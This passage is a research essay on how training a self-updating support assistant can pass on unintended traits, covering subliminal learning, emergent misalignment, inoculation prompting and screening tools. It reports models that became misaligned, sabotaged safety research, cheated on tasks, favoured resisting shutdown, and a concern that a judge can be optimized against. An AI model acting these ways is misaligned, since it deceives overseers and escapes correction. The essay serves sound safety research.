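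Several later experiments did find transfer with full fine-tuning. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues trained a text-and-image Qwen model on 100,000 number lists from a teacher that loved cats, then had it interpret prompts for an image generator. With the prompt "My favorite animal.", full fine-tuning raised the share of cat pictures by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 9.9 for LoRA. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also reports transfer in a small model under full fine-tuning, with the simplest optimizer. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), some teachers got their trait from a steering vector. Their fully fine-tuned students acquired the preference for all three animals, owls, cats and dogs, though less strongly than LoRA students for two of them. With prompted teachers and a similar amount of data,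 full fine-tuning barely passed the trait on.

The cat-picture result comes from two students and one prompt, and the steering-vector result from a single run, but together they suggest that "artifact" is too strong a word. The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement, since Amjith and colleagues used ten times as many lists as Nief and colleagues or Blank and colleagues, though they also used a different model and measure. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that, with a prompted teacher and about 10,000 examples, full fine-tuning passes on little or none of the teacher's trait in the open models that researchers have tested.

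The largest effects in the original study also remain unexplained. Cloud and colleagues got them by fine-tuning GPT models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the training method the service uses. Nief and colleagues acknowledge that they could study only open models.

For self-updates, the dispute is less reassuring than the title suggests, because a company that updates a model every day has good reasons to use adapters, as SEAL does. An engineer could question the adapter's rank, which would appear in the update directive, but no single rank is safe, since the cat preference was strongest at rank 8 and the owl preference at rank 64. Prompt sensitivity isn't much protection either. A support assistant runs under nearly the same system prompt all day, and if its training examples use that prompt too, the training context matches the one in use. Nief and colleagues also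 confirmed that some traits pass with an empty system prompt, apparently through the formatting markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. Training without those markers removed the effect, so plain statements like SEAL's notes may be safer than examples formatted as conversations.

### A model that trains on its own text

A model that writes its own training data satisfies the shared-weights condition, but it normally has no trait to pass on that it doesn't already have. Suppose the support assistant writes answers to a question $x$ with nothing unusual in its context, and the company trains it on all of them. At the start of training, the average push on its weights is

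$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x) = 0,$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$. The result is zero because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are. Any actual push comes from chance in a limited batch, or from selection. SEAL selects notes deliberately, for example, to push the model toward notes that score well.

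If the model had a cue $c$ in its context while writing the answers and the company then trains it without that cue, the average is no longer zero. The answers come from $p_\theta(\cdot\mid c,x)$, so training moves the model's ordinary behavior toward its behavior under the cue. The praised refusals in the previous section arose the same way, since only the teacher saw the remark.

For the support assistant, the cue could be an ordinary business decision. Suppose that on 1 December a manager adds a temporary line to the system prompt for the holidays: "You love saying yes to customers." The assistant writes 2,000 training examples a day, or 62,000 by the end of the month. Because refunds are sensitive, software removes every example about refunds or exceptions to the rules. The reviewer reads the rest, which cover password resets, delivery times and store hours, and finds them all accurate.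 The company trains the assistant on them with the standard prompt, because the holiday line is temporary. If the trait has passed into the weights, then after the manager deletes the line on 2 January, the assistant will still be more willing than it was in November to refund a customer who has no receipt, even though it trained on no examples about refunds.

No one has run this experiment, and there are reasons to doubt that the effect would be strong. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually use tens of thousands of examples. The company would reach that number within weeks, but it would spread the examples over 31 updates, each starting from different weights. A reviewer might also notice some of the eagerness in the wording of the answers. But Dubiński and colleagues suggest that subliminal learning may amplify behavior a model already has,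 and most assistants already lean toward agreeing with people.

A prompt instruction meant to discourage something could have the opposite effect. Amjith and colleagues trained student models on number lists from a teacher model prompted to hate cats. The students named a cat as the animal they loved in 39 percent of answers, compared with 42 percent for students of a teacher that loved cats and 8 percent for the original model. However, students of a teacher that hated owls never named owls as their favorite, so the result depends on the trait. An assistant told to avoid a rival's product while it writes training examples might or might not mention the product more often after training on them.

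The cue can also come from an agent's own memory. Shao and colleagues studied a customer-service agent that came to associate refunds with good ratings through its memory of past conversations. If an agent like that also wrote training examples with its memory loaded, the association could move from the memory, which staff can read and delete, into the weights.

The company can reduce this risk with little effort by having the assistant write its examples under the same prompt that the training uses, with no memory loaded. If that isn't practical, the reviewer should receive the full context for the batch, including the system prompt and any memory. The reviewer would notice the holiday line there immediately, but would find little sign of it in 2,000 answers about password resets.

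If the company has trained a trial copy, software can look for a trait in the adapter itself, in addition to the usual tests of behavior. Amjith and colleagues built a method that scores each of 12,688 English words by how strongly the adapter's changes line up with the model's internal representation of that word. Among 30 students with a favorite animal or color, the right word ranked first for 24 and in the top ten for all 30. The method needs no training data, but it can only pick from a list of candidate words or phrases, and it can miss things the teacher dislikes. The same ranking didn't put the animal or color in the top ten for any of 19 students whose teacher had hated it.

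A rollback can recreate the original experiment more closely than a prompt does. Suppose Tuesday's update made the assistant too generous, and on Friday the company restores Monday's checkpoint. To keep three days of learning, an engineer retrains the restored model on the examples from Wednesday through Friday, which a reviewer has already approved. But the overgenerous version wrote those examples. It is now a teacher with the trait in its weights, and the restored model is a student from the same checkpoint without the trait. It would be safer to discard the approved examples and have the restored model write new ones from the original conversations.

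## How well people predict what a model will learn from data

A reviewer of a training example has to judge whether it is correct, whether the company wants the assistant to learn it, and what else the assistant will learn from it. Suppose an example tells a customer that a jacket bought 45 days ago is too old to return. The reviewer can check that answer against the returns policy, and a manager can say whether the assistant should also offer store credit. But nobody can look up whether training on 300 similar answers will make the assistant turn away a customer whose new heater caught fire.

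The experiments on refusals and subliminal learning show that such side effects happen, but they didn't test whether people expected them. Researchers did test this for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow training on insecure code.

### A model trained on insecure code

Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code for a study of whether models can describe their own behavior. The model rated itself low on alignment with human values, so they asked it questions unrelated to code. They reported the results in February 2025, and according to Nature Asia, *Nature* published a version in 2026.

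The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said in an interview that the model trained on this data only once (Filan, 2025). Afterwards it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight open-ended questions the team had picked out, and 6 percent of the time on a set of questions fixed in advance. The original model gave almost none in thousands of samples. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, the retrained model sometimes named leading Nazis and at other times Gandhi and Martin Luther King.

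The team then varied the data to find out what caused the change. The table gives the results for GPT-4o as Evans described them to Filan and in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*.

| Training data | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, flaw not mentioned | Misaligned 20 percent of the time on the selected questions |
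| Secure code for nearly identical requests | Misaligned 1 to 2 percent of the time at most |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a computer security class | Mostly normal |
| Insecure code if a trigger appears in the prompt, secure code otherwise | Misaligned only when the trigger appears |
| Helpful answers to harmful requests | Rarely misaligned, though the model now helps with dangerous requests |
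| Number lists with bad associations, such as 666 | Misaligned only when the question resembles the training format |

In the security-class version, the answers still contain insecure code and only the request is different. A reviewer who read only the answers couldn't tell the harmful dataset from the mostly harmless one.

A security engineer who checked the original dataset would have rejected it, but would have expected training on it to make the model write insecure code, not admire Nazis. Such expectations can affect how many errors a reviewer tolerates. A reviewer who expects wrong answers about car maintenance to cause only more wrong answers on that subject may let a few through.

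Researchers at OpenAI tested data of that kind in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Every dataset caused more misalignment than the insecure code. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a reviewer is also more likely to miss them.

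The effect also varies between models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk from April 2025, Evans reported that it was stronger in GPT-4.1, and he recalled to Filan that the rate on the selected questions was about 60 percent. Weaker models showed much less of the effect when trained on the insecure code. Evans suggests that they may not represent what makes the code harmful, which is that the user didn't ask for a flaw and probably won't notice it. If he is right, a batch that had little effect on one model could have a much larger effect on its successor.

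### Why one bad habit spreads

Evans's explanation is about the character a model plays when it answers as an assistant. Models learn to imitate many kinds of writers from internet text, and later training settles them on a helpful character. Training on insecure code makes a model more likely to write such code, and one way it can do this is by changing the character.

A simplified calculation shows why the change might be broad. Let $B$ be a character who is malicious in general, and $N$ one who is helpful except when writing Python. After training on data $D$, the odds between them are

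$$\frac{P(B\mid D)}{P(N\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid B)}{P(D\mid N)}\cdot\frac{P(B)}{P(N)}.$$

Both characters would write the insecure code, so the first ratio on the right is about 1, and the odds depend on how common each character was in the model's earlier training. The internet contains many general villains and very few characters who are good except that they sabotage Python code. If general villains were 100 times as common, the odds would be 100 to 1 whether the model saw ten examples or 6,000. An ordinary helpful assistant would give flawed code to a student who asked for it, so the security-class data can be explained without either character.

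Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, and the retrained model switched between good and bad answers instead of settling on one character. Evans says there is no full explanation yet. But if the account is roughly right, a reviewer can see $D$ but not the other thing a forecast requires, $P(B)/P(N)$, which depends on text the model trained on years earlier.

### What researchers expected

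Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who didn't know the results. *On emergent misalignment*, a commentary from the time, reproduces Evans's description of the survey. The respondents judged how surprising each outcome on a long list would be, with the real results hidden among other plausible ones. Overall, they found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

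Hiding the real results was a good precaution, because people easily convince themselves afterwards that they had predicted them. When the paper appeared, some readers called the finding obvious, but Colin Fraser, a commentator who had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others, was still surprised by it.

The survey is still weak evidence about reviewers. Evans later called it "a little survey", and his summary omits the number of respondents and their scores. It measured surprise rather than forecasts, and a person can be surprised by an outcome they had given a one in ten chance. The respondents also judged short descriptions of results, whereas a reviewer would have the 6,000 examples. However, reading more flawed Python would hardly have led anyone to expect the model to bring up Hitler, and the respondents probably knew far more about training than a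 support manager does.

The survey also measured what people expected before anyone had published such a result. A reviewer who has heard of emergent misalignment would now worry about a batch of sabotaged code. That knowledge may not help with other kinds of data, and the same research team has since produced examples where nothing in the data is harmful.

### Accurate examples with unexpected effects

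Evans and his colleagues trained models on about 200 examples in which a user asks for the name of a bird and the assistant gives one that was used in the 19th century but has since gone out of fashion. Afterwards, some, but not all, of the models sometimes named the electric telegraph as a recent invention, wrote in a period style and expressed outdated views about women. The researchers hadn't been looking for this effect.

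A reviewer could have confirmed every bird name in an old field guide, and the purpose could have been legitimate, since a museum might want a guide that uses period vocabulary. The reviewer would still have failed to predict what the model would learn. Suppose the support company wants its assistant to recognize discontinued products, and the assistant writes 200 examples from a 1998 catalogue. The reviewer would check that each old name matched the right product. After training, the assistant might also start quoting 1998 prices or telling customers to send a fax, though this is a guess based on the bird example.

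In another experiment, the team wrote 90 harmless answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his taste in music. No single answer identifies him, and the team left out politics. The model trained on them said its name was Adolf Hitler and expressed his political aims. About 70 facts were enough to produce this effect. When the facts made up 3 percent of an otherwise normal dataset and had slightly different formatting, the model adopted the persona only for questions in that format.

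Three percent of the support assistant's daily batch would be 60 examples. A reviewer who marked each one "fine" or "not fine" would pass all of them, because what a model learns from them depends on the combination. Evans concedes that a person might recognize someone as famous as Hitler from the list. The same method worked with early US presidents, whom fewer reviewers would recognize from their dinner preferences.

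### Changing the prompt changes the lesson

If changing the user's request can remove most of the harm from training on insecure code, a developer could try making such changes on purpose. Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, describe adding a prompt during training that asks for the unwanted behavior, then removing it when the model goes into use.

*Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) reports that models trained on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" showed no emergent misalignment when tested with no system prompt or with one describing a helpful and honest assistant. A reviewer who saw the word "evil" in the training prompt would probably reject the update, even though that prompt made the training less harmful.

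The other paper, subtitled *Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment*, offers a way to predict the effect. In simplified form, the theory in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) comes to

$$\Delta T \approx k\,(T^{*} - T_{s}),$$

where $\Delta T$ is the change in a trait under the ordinary prompt, $T^{*}$ is how strongly the training answers show the trait, $T_s$ is how strongly the original model shows it under the training prompt, and $k$ is the share of the learning that carries over. Suppose 90 percent of a batch's answers are curt, the assistant is curt 10 percent of the time, and $k$ is 0.8. Ordinary training would make it curt 64 points more often. If a training prompt asking for curt answers already produces them 85 percent of the time, the rise is only 4 points, because the data contains little that the prompt hasn't already brought out.

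The researchers tested this on 3,372 instructions, half for training and half for evaluation. When they trained a model toward answers that were both playful and brief, using a prompt that asked for brevity during training made the model almost as playful as ordinary training did, but hardly any briefer. How strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training predicted the prompt's effect on training, with some exceptions. This prediction takes little compute, but it requires running the model, because people cannot determine $T_s$ by reading the data.

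The holiday prompt in the previous section would work the other way round, because it was missing during training. So a reviewer would need to know both a line's wording and when it was present.

The protection is also incomplete. Models inoculated against insecure code became misaligned again under the prompt "You are evil". Prompts about code also did this to some degree, including "You write secure code", which a company might well use.

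### Training models to make the forecast

A model might be better than a person at predicting how it will change. Showing it the examples in a prompt is not enough, because emergent misalignment appears after fine-tuning but not when the same examples are in the prompt. In *Training model to predict its own generalization*, Qiu therefore trained models to forecast the effects of fine-tuning. For each pair of 100 subjects on which people seek advice, Qiu fine-tuned a model on bad advice about one subject, such as careers, and recorded its answers to questions about the other, such as finance. Qiu then showed the original model a sample of the bad advice and trained it to give the answers that the fine-tuned version had given.

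Half the subjects supplied 2,500 pairs for training, and the other half were used for testing. A language model graded how harmful each answer was, from 0 to 100, and Qiu compared the forecasts with the grades the fine-tuned models actually received. A forecaster with 4 billion parameters predicted the grades more accurately than the same model without forecasting training, and more accurately than reusing results from other subject pairs. A forecaster with half a billion parameters didn't beat the reused results.

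Qiu points out that anyone who had seen a few cases of bad advice spreading could guess the others, so it's unclear whether the forecaster would beat a person. The forecaster did poorly on a less obvious case, in which the training data used former German names for cities that are now Polish, such as Danzig. When asked which country suffers most from aggression and which is too aggressive, the fine-tuned model named Poland and Germany, but the forecaster had predicted Belgium and Montenegro. Qiu couldn't test the truly surprising cases, because none of them appeared in models of 14 billion weights or fewer.

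Researchers have made more progress on forecasting the intended result. *TuneAhead* predicts, before fine-tuning starts, the score a model will reach, and it came within three percentage points in 95.1 percent of 370 runs. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests whether language models can forecast the rest of a training run from its early measurements. On fine-tuning runs, the best models scored 0.63 to 0.65 on a measure of skill, compared with 0.55 for a curve-fitting program. Adding a written description of the run or its code did not consistently improve the forecasts across 200 runs, but a description helped when it stated a change specific to that run. If people are similar, a reviewer would learn more from a note on how an update differs from the previous one than from a general statement of purpose.

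In experiments on synthetic data, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) finds that misalignment spread further from tasks the model had learned well than from tasks it performed poorly. This is a partial clue to which training examples might cause side effects. The support company already knows from its tests which subjects its assistant handles best, so a reviewer could read examples on those subjects most carefully, though it would be natural to concentrate on the weak ones.

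### Whether ordinary updates are easier to predict

Researchers built or selected many of these datasets to produce a surprise, and uneventful fine-tuning runs are unlikely to be published. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the Hitler setup was contrived, that the team had adjusted it to make it work, and that it's unclear whether anything similar would happen by accident.

Ordinary data also seems to weaken the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes fine-tuning two models separately on risky financial advice, extreme sports and bad medical advice, with ordinary chat making up half of each dataset. Only one of the six resulting models became significantly misaligned, at 18 percent. Some of the reported misalignment may also be measurement error. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small Qwen model scored as misaligned on the usual test after fine-tuning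 on harmless real-world datasets, and concludes from reading the answers that the test overestimates the effect.

These are good reasons to doubt that every flawed batch corrupts a model, but they don't make the results easier to predict. Evans describes a dataset of recipes in which only the fish and seafood dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave normal advice on making money quickly, but when the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. The ordinary recipes had confined the misalignment to topics related to the sea, which few testers would check. In the support company's case, bad answers about gift cards might do harm only when a customer mentions a gift.

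The effect is also sensitive to details that reviewers are unlikely to check. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but this result depended largely on the length of the answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Anyone who had relied on the early result would have approved a repair that didn't last. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a low overall misalignment rate can also hide large shifts in particular behaviors.

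Some of the evidence also comes from training that nobody designed to produce surprising results. Evans describes a follow-up at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which researchers used their usual method to train a model on coding tasks, some of which allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat and then showed other bad behavior, including attempts to sabotage safety research. Anthropic also found mild misalignment in internal models that it had trained only to answer every request. The grade-school math problems that undid Llama 2's refusals were a standard dataset.

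Most daily updates to a support assistant would probably do roughly what the reviewer expects. But if one in 200 had a serious effect that nobody foresaw, and the updates were independent, the chance of at least one such update in a year would be $1 - 0.995^{365}$, or about 84 percent.

The company could measure how well its reviewer predicts changes in refusals. Before each trial copy is tested, the reviewer would write down the probability $p$ that the refusal rate will fall by more than two points. After the tests, the company would record the outcome $o$ as 1 if the rate fell that far and 0 if it didn't. The reviewer's score would be the average of $(p - o)^2$ over many updates, with lower scores being better. If nine of 90 updates lowered the rate that much, someone who wrote "10 percent" for every update without opening the file would score 0.09. A reviewer who reads 300,000 words a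 day and scores no better than 0.09 may still be catching wrong refund limits, but isn't predicting changes in refusals.

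## Tools that estimate an update's effect before training

Software might forecast side effects better than a flat guess even if the support company's reviewer can't. Some methods run the proposed examples through the current model without training on them, and others ask a second model to judge the examples. Developers of the largest models need this help too. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and that made the model more dishonest after deployment.

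### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. Software finds the vector by comparing activations with and without the trait, much as it finds the steering vectors that help explain subliminal learning. The method came out of Anthropic in 2025.

To screen a batch, the software takes each question $x_i$ with its proposed answer $y_i$ and has the current model write its own answer, $y'_i$. It then measures how much further the proposed answers lie along the trait's direction $v$:

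$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y'_i)\big]\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $a$ is the model's average activation over the words of an answer and $n$ is the number of examples. The reviewer gets one score per trait for the batch and a list of the examples that raise it most. Suppose a customer wants a refund on a used kettle. If the proposed answer flatters the customer and agrees, while the model would have politely declined, the example scores high for flattery. A cheerful greeting that the model already writes scores about zero, because training on it would teach the model little.

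Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, write that the 2025 work found strong correlations between where training data falls along these directions and how the model's character later changes. The method needs access to the model's activations, which the support company has, and a vector for each trait the company is concerned about.

In a self-update, the model wrote the proposed answers too. If it wrote them under its usual prompt and nobody selected among them, the two sets of answers come from the same source and $\Delta P$ should be near zero. A value clearly different from zero would point to selection or to a cue in the context, such as the manager's holiday line about saying yes to customers. No one has tested whether the score would pick up such a cue in 2,000 answers about password resets.

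### Imitating the update

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, who are not the group that built SCoL, try to imitate an update's effect without changing any weights. They run every proposed example through the model and average the activations at the last token, which gives one list of numbers, $h$, for each layer. While the model answers test questions, they add that average to its activations:

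$$\tilde a = a + \alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The reviewer sees how often the altered model gives an answer of concern.

The test data carried a hidden preference, and people and language models had already removed anything that seemed related to it. A keyword search and a check by GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in what was left. The table gives the percentage of answers in which Qwen3-14B named the preferred thing.

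| Hidden preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two predictions are good. For Reagan, a reviewer would have expected a mild preference, but the trained model named almost no one else. The New York prediction was in the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data also lowered the New York figure, to 0.8 percent, so the planted preference probably didn't cause the drop.

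The predicted rate also depends heavily on the strength $\alpha$. With four Reagan examples, it was 15.6 percent at a strength of 1, 17.6 percent at 2, and zero at 3, where the model's output broke down. Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to the true outcome, a reviewer who doesn't yet know the outcome would do worse.

The prediction took about 450 seconds of processor time on Qwen3, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 seconds for the training itself. Saving half an hour a day is little reason to skip training a trial copy. The datasets also contained only biased examples, and Wang and colleagues expect prediction to be harder on mixed data, which a real batch would contain.

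### Gradient scoring

The math problems that weakened Llama 2's refusals did so largely because their gradients conflicted with those of the refusals. Gradient scoring looks for such conflicts one example at a time. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, started with ten harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a safe one. They gave each candidate example $z$ the score

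$$s(z) = g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}},$$

where $g(z)$ is the example's gradient, scaled to a standard length and computed on the first ten tokens of the answer, and $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ are the average gradients for the two sets of reference answers. A high score means that a training step on $z$ would make the harmful answers more likely, relative to the safe ones.

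He et al. used the score to find dangerous examples in two public collections of everyday instructions, Alpaca and Dolly, after a keyword search had removed openly harmful entries. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model separately on the 100 highest-scoring examples from each collection. Before fine-tuning, the model answered none of 520 harmful requests. Afterwards it answered 66.5 percent with the Alpaca examples and 53.3 percent with the Dolly ones, compared with 13.0 and 8.2 percent for 100 random examples. When trained on 100 openly harmful examples, it answered 65.8 percent.

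A filter works only if the lowest-scoring examples are safe to train on. The 100 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples gave a rate of 3.8 percent, which is encouraging. But when He and colleagues left out the safe reference answers, the lowest-scoring examples gave a rate of 53.1 percent, slightly worse than the 46.6 percent for the highest-scoring ones, so a filter built only from harmful answers would have been useless. On Dolly, even the full score, which uses both kinds of answers, gave 17.5 percent for the bottom 100, about twice the rate for random examples. Results varied so much between runs that this gap may be due to chance, but they give little support for the filter.

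The score also produces false alarms. Many of the examples it ranked as most dangerous were bulleted lists and math. A support assistant explains password resets and returns in numbered steps, so a strict cutoff might remove some of its most useful answers.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a related filter for self-distillation, where the answers don't exist until training starts. For each harmless prompt $x$, they calculate the weight change $\Delta\theta(x)$ that one training step would make, and the score is

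$$s(x) = \nabla_\theta J \cdot \Delta\theta(x).$$

Here $J$ measures how much more likely the model is to give a compliant answer than a safe one to a separate set of harmful requests. A positive score predicts that the step would make the model more compliant. Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose the 20 prompts with the lowest scores and trained on them for 200 steps. Qwen3's compliance with unsafe requests fell from 31 percent to 28 percent when the teacher wrote the answers and to 23 percent when the student did, but Phi-4's compliance roughly doubled in both cases. They call the filter coarse.

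Part of the trouble may be that the researchers computed the scores once, on the original weights, whereas they recalculated them every 20 steps when choosing prompts to cause harm. The filter also needs examples of compliant answers, which they took from a model that had already become misaligned. The support company would have to make or borrow such a model and keep it away from customers.

### The methods on one dataset

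Xiao and Aranguri compared three ways of ranking training data on OLMo 2, an open model with public training data. Its last stage of training used 378,341 pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected, and pushed the model toward the accepted one. Before this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version answered almost no harmful requests that came with a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. Afterwards it answered 7.6 percent of them. Many of the top-ranked pairs had their labels swapped, so the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

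Xiao and Aranguri tested three ways of ranking the training pairs. One compared each pair with an activation direction for the bad behavior, another used gradients, and the third used a language model's ratings of how toxic the answers were. They removed the top-ranked pairs, retrained the model from the same checkpoint and measured the rate of harmful answers again.

| Ranking method | Cost of ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
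|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation direction | $30 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Gradients | $320 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| Model judge | $500 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Random choice | none | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 |

The activation direction gave the best result when the researchers removed the most data, but the model judge did best with 3,000 pairs, which is closer to the number people could read. Random removal moved the rate by up to a point, so smaller differences mean little. None of the three methods changed the math or instruction-following scores.

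At these rates, ranking the support assistant's 2,000 daily examples would cost less than three dollars by any method. That excludes the cost of preparation. To build the direction, Xiao and Aranguri wrote 8,000 harmful prompts and collected 100 answers to each one in four conditions (before and after training, with and without the extra instruction), or 3.2 million answers in total. They then kept 150 of the prompts. The gradient method used the same 150, and the judge needed only a description of toxicity.

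The direction and the gradients therefore depended on a model that had already gone wrong. The company could use them after an incident by building a direction from Tuesday's bad update and screening later batches for the same problem. Xiao and Aranguri found that activations for harmful answers before and after training had a similarity of 0.89 to 0.96 out of 1. A direction may therefore still work after an update or two, but nobody has checked whether it would work after ninety.

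Removing every pair whose accepted answer came from one of the four models that contributed most to the problem lowered the rate to between 1.2 and 3.3 percent, depending on the ranking used to pick the four. A self-updating assistant's training data has only one author, but a record of which version wrote each example would allow a similar check.

### Asking another model

A language model can also read the batch and predict the update's effect. Ye and colleagues built a large test of such predictions. Their software searched for datasets of about 150 questions and answers that look ordinary but change a model's behavior, and it found 6,575, each aimed at one of eight behaviors. One dataset contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responded to criticism by apologizing repeatedly.

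Twenty-one machine-learning researchers and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then looked at a selection of 64 datasets and predicted one of the eight behaviors that each would cause. Most datasets caused several, so a random choice was right half the time. The researchers were right in 63 percent of trials and the model in 86 percent.

Both figures overstate the forecasters' skill. Of the 64 datasets, 67 percent made the trained model more likely to resist being shut down, so someone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol gave it often, and it accounts for most of GPT-5.6 Sol's correct answers beyond the intended behaviors. On only the behavior that each dataset was built to cause, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57 percent and the researchers 21 percent, where chance was 12.5 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore did predict better than the researchers, but it still missed the intended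 effect in more than four cases out of ten. Larger models weren't reliably better.

For 20 percent of all the datasets, none of the three model judges picked the intended behavior from a list of eight. The search that produced these datasets favored ones whose intended behavior judges couldn't identify, so an ordinary batch should be easier to judge. But every dataset had a side effect, so the experiment can't show how often a judge would flag a harmless one.

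False alarms matter because harmful updates are probably rare. Suppose one update in 200 is harmful, and a judge flags 80 percent of harmful updates and 5 percent of harmless ones. The chance that a flagged update is harmful is

$$\frac{0.005\times 0.8}{0.005\times 0.8 + 0.995\times 0.05} \approx 0.07.$$

The reviewer would dismiss about 12 flags for each correct one, and might start to dismiss them all.

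*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses a task better suited to measuring this, in which a forecaster predicts whether fine-tuning on a dataset would increase a particular failure by more than harmless fine-tuning normally does. In the best approach, a model inspected the data and scored how consistently it pushed toward that failure and how broadly it pushed toward bad behavior in general. This approach beat chance, and on mixed data the scores identified harmful examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had missed. Editing real training data based on the scores often improved the model's results on multiple-choice tests of misalignment, but it wasn't clear that its behavior improved.

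### When the judge is related to the writer

The support assistant is the cheapest judge of its own data, but a poor one. An assistant that has become too ready to grant refunds will write generous answers and then rate them as normal. Its standards would also shift with every update, so a gradual decline might never trigger a flag. A frozen copy of the original model would at least keep the standard fixed, and a model from another developer is less likely to share the assistant's blind spots.

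Twenty models wrote the answers in OLMo 2's training data, and GPT-4o graded them to decide which to accept, so the mislabeled pairs came from GPT-4o's grading. GPT-4o was also one of the twenty writers, and its accepted answers appeared unusually often among the 3,000 ranked most harmful. Favoritism toward its own answers can't be the whole explanation, because accepted answers from InternLM and Gemma were also unusually common there.

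Independence doesn't solve everything. Ye and colleagues made some of their datasets by subliminal learning, and training on these still changed the model's behavior after a keyword filter and a model judge had removed every answer that hinted at the trait.

A judge also becomes less reliable if the system being judged can optimize against it. Ye and colleagues guided their search with a small Gemma model and used different models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, for the final scores, because a long enough search will find data that a particular judge overrates. SEAL would have the same problem if its reward included a judge's approval, so the company should screen updates with a judge that plays no part in training.

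### Reading groups instead of examples

Software can also sort a batch into a few dozen groups for a person to read, which can reveal problems that no single example contains. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes how developers assemble training data from blocks, each written for some purpose, and how the model can learn unintended patterns from the combination. Suppose 140 of the assistant's examples mention gift cards, and 131 of those end with a store credit because they came from a week when the gift-card system was down. Each answer was right at the time. A reviewer reading them one by one among 1,860 others might not notice the pattern, but a table of topics and outcomes would make it obvious.

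In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) group data by concept. They use a network that, like a transcoder, separates a model's activations into features. For data with accepted and rejected answers, statistical tests find the features that differ most between the two, and an interface shows them to a person as concepts the model might learn. They applied the method to Dolci, a widely used public dataset, and found that training on it made a model easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

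The person can then block a concept instead of rejecting the whole batch. The options include removing the examples that show it, subtracting it from the reward, and adding a training prompt that asks for it, as in inoculation prompting. Bhalla and colleagues tested these interventions by rewriting the answers to 5 percent of the training prompts to show a trait such as overconfidence, which was enough for a Llama model to pick it up. The interventions reduced the traits substantially, although removing the affected text was less reliable for diffuse traits. The support assistant's examples have no rejected answers to compare with, but the model's own ordinary answers could take their place, as they do for persona vectors.

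Xiao and Aranguri grouped a small random sample of training pairs by the changes in the model's behavior that each pair matched. One group had taught the model to put titles in bold, and another to reply at length to "Hi". A third contained the harmful requests with the labels reversed. Nobody had specified these groups in advance, but a person still had to recognize which one was dangerous. The method compares the model before and after training, so the company would have to train a trial copy first.

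Grouping works badly for rare problems. A single example containing a customer's home address would go unnoticed in a larger group, whereas sixty unusual answers about one man's tastes in music and food would probably form a group that stood out.

### Traits nobody has listed

Persona vectors, gradient scores and imitated updates can be used to predict changes only in traits for which someone has prepared a vector, reference answers or test questions. The support company would probably prepare these for refusals, honesty and refunds, but would be unlikely to do so for a fondness for 19th-century vocabulary.

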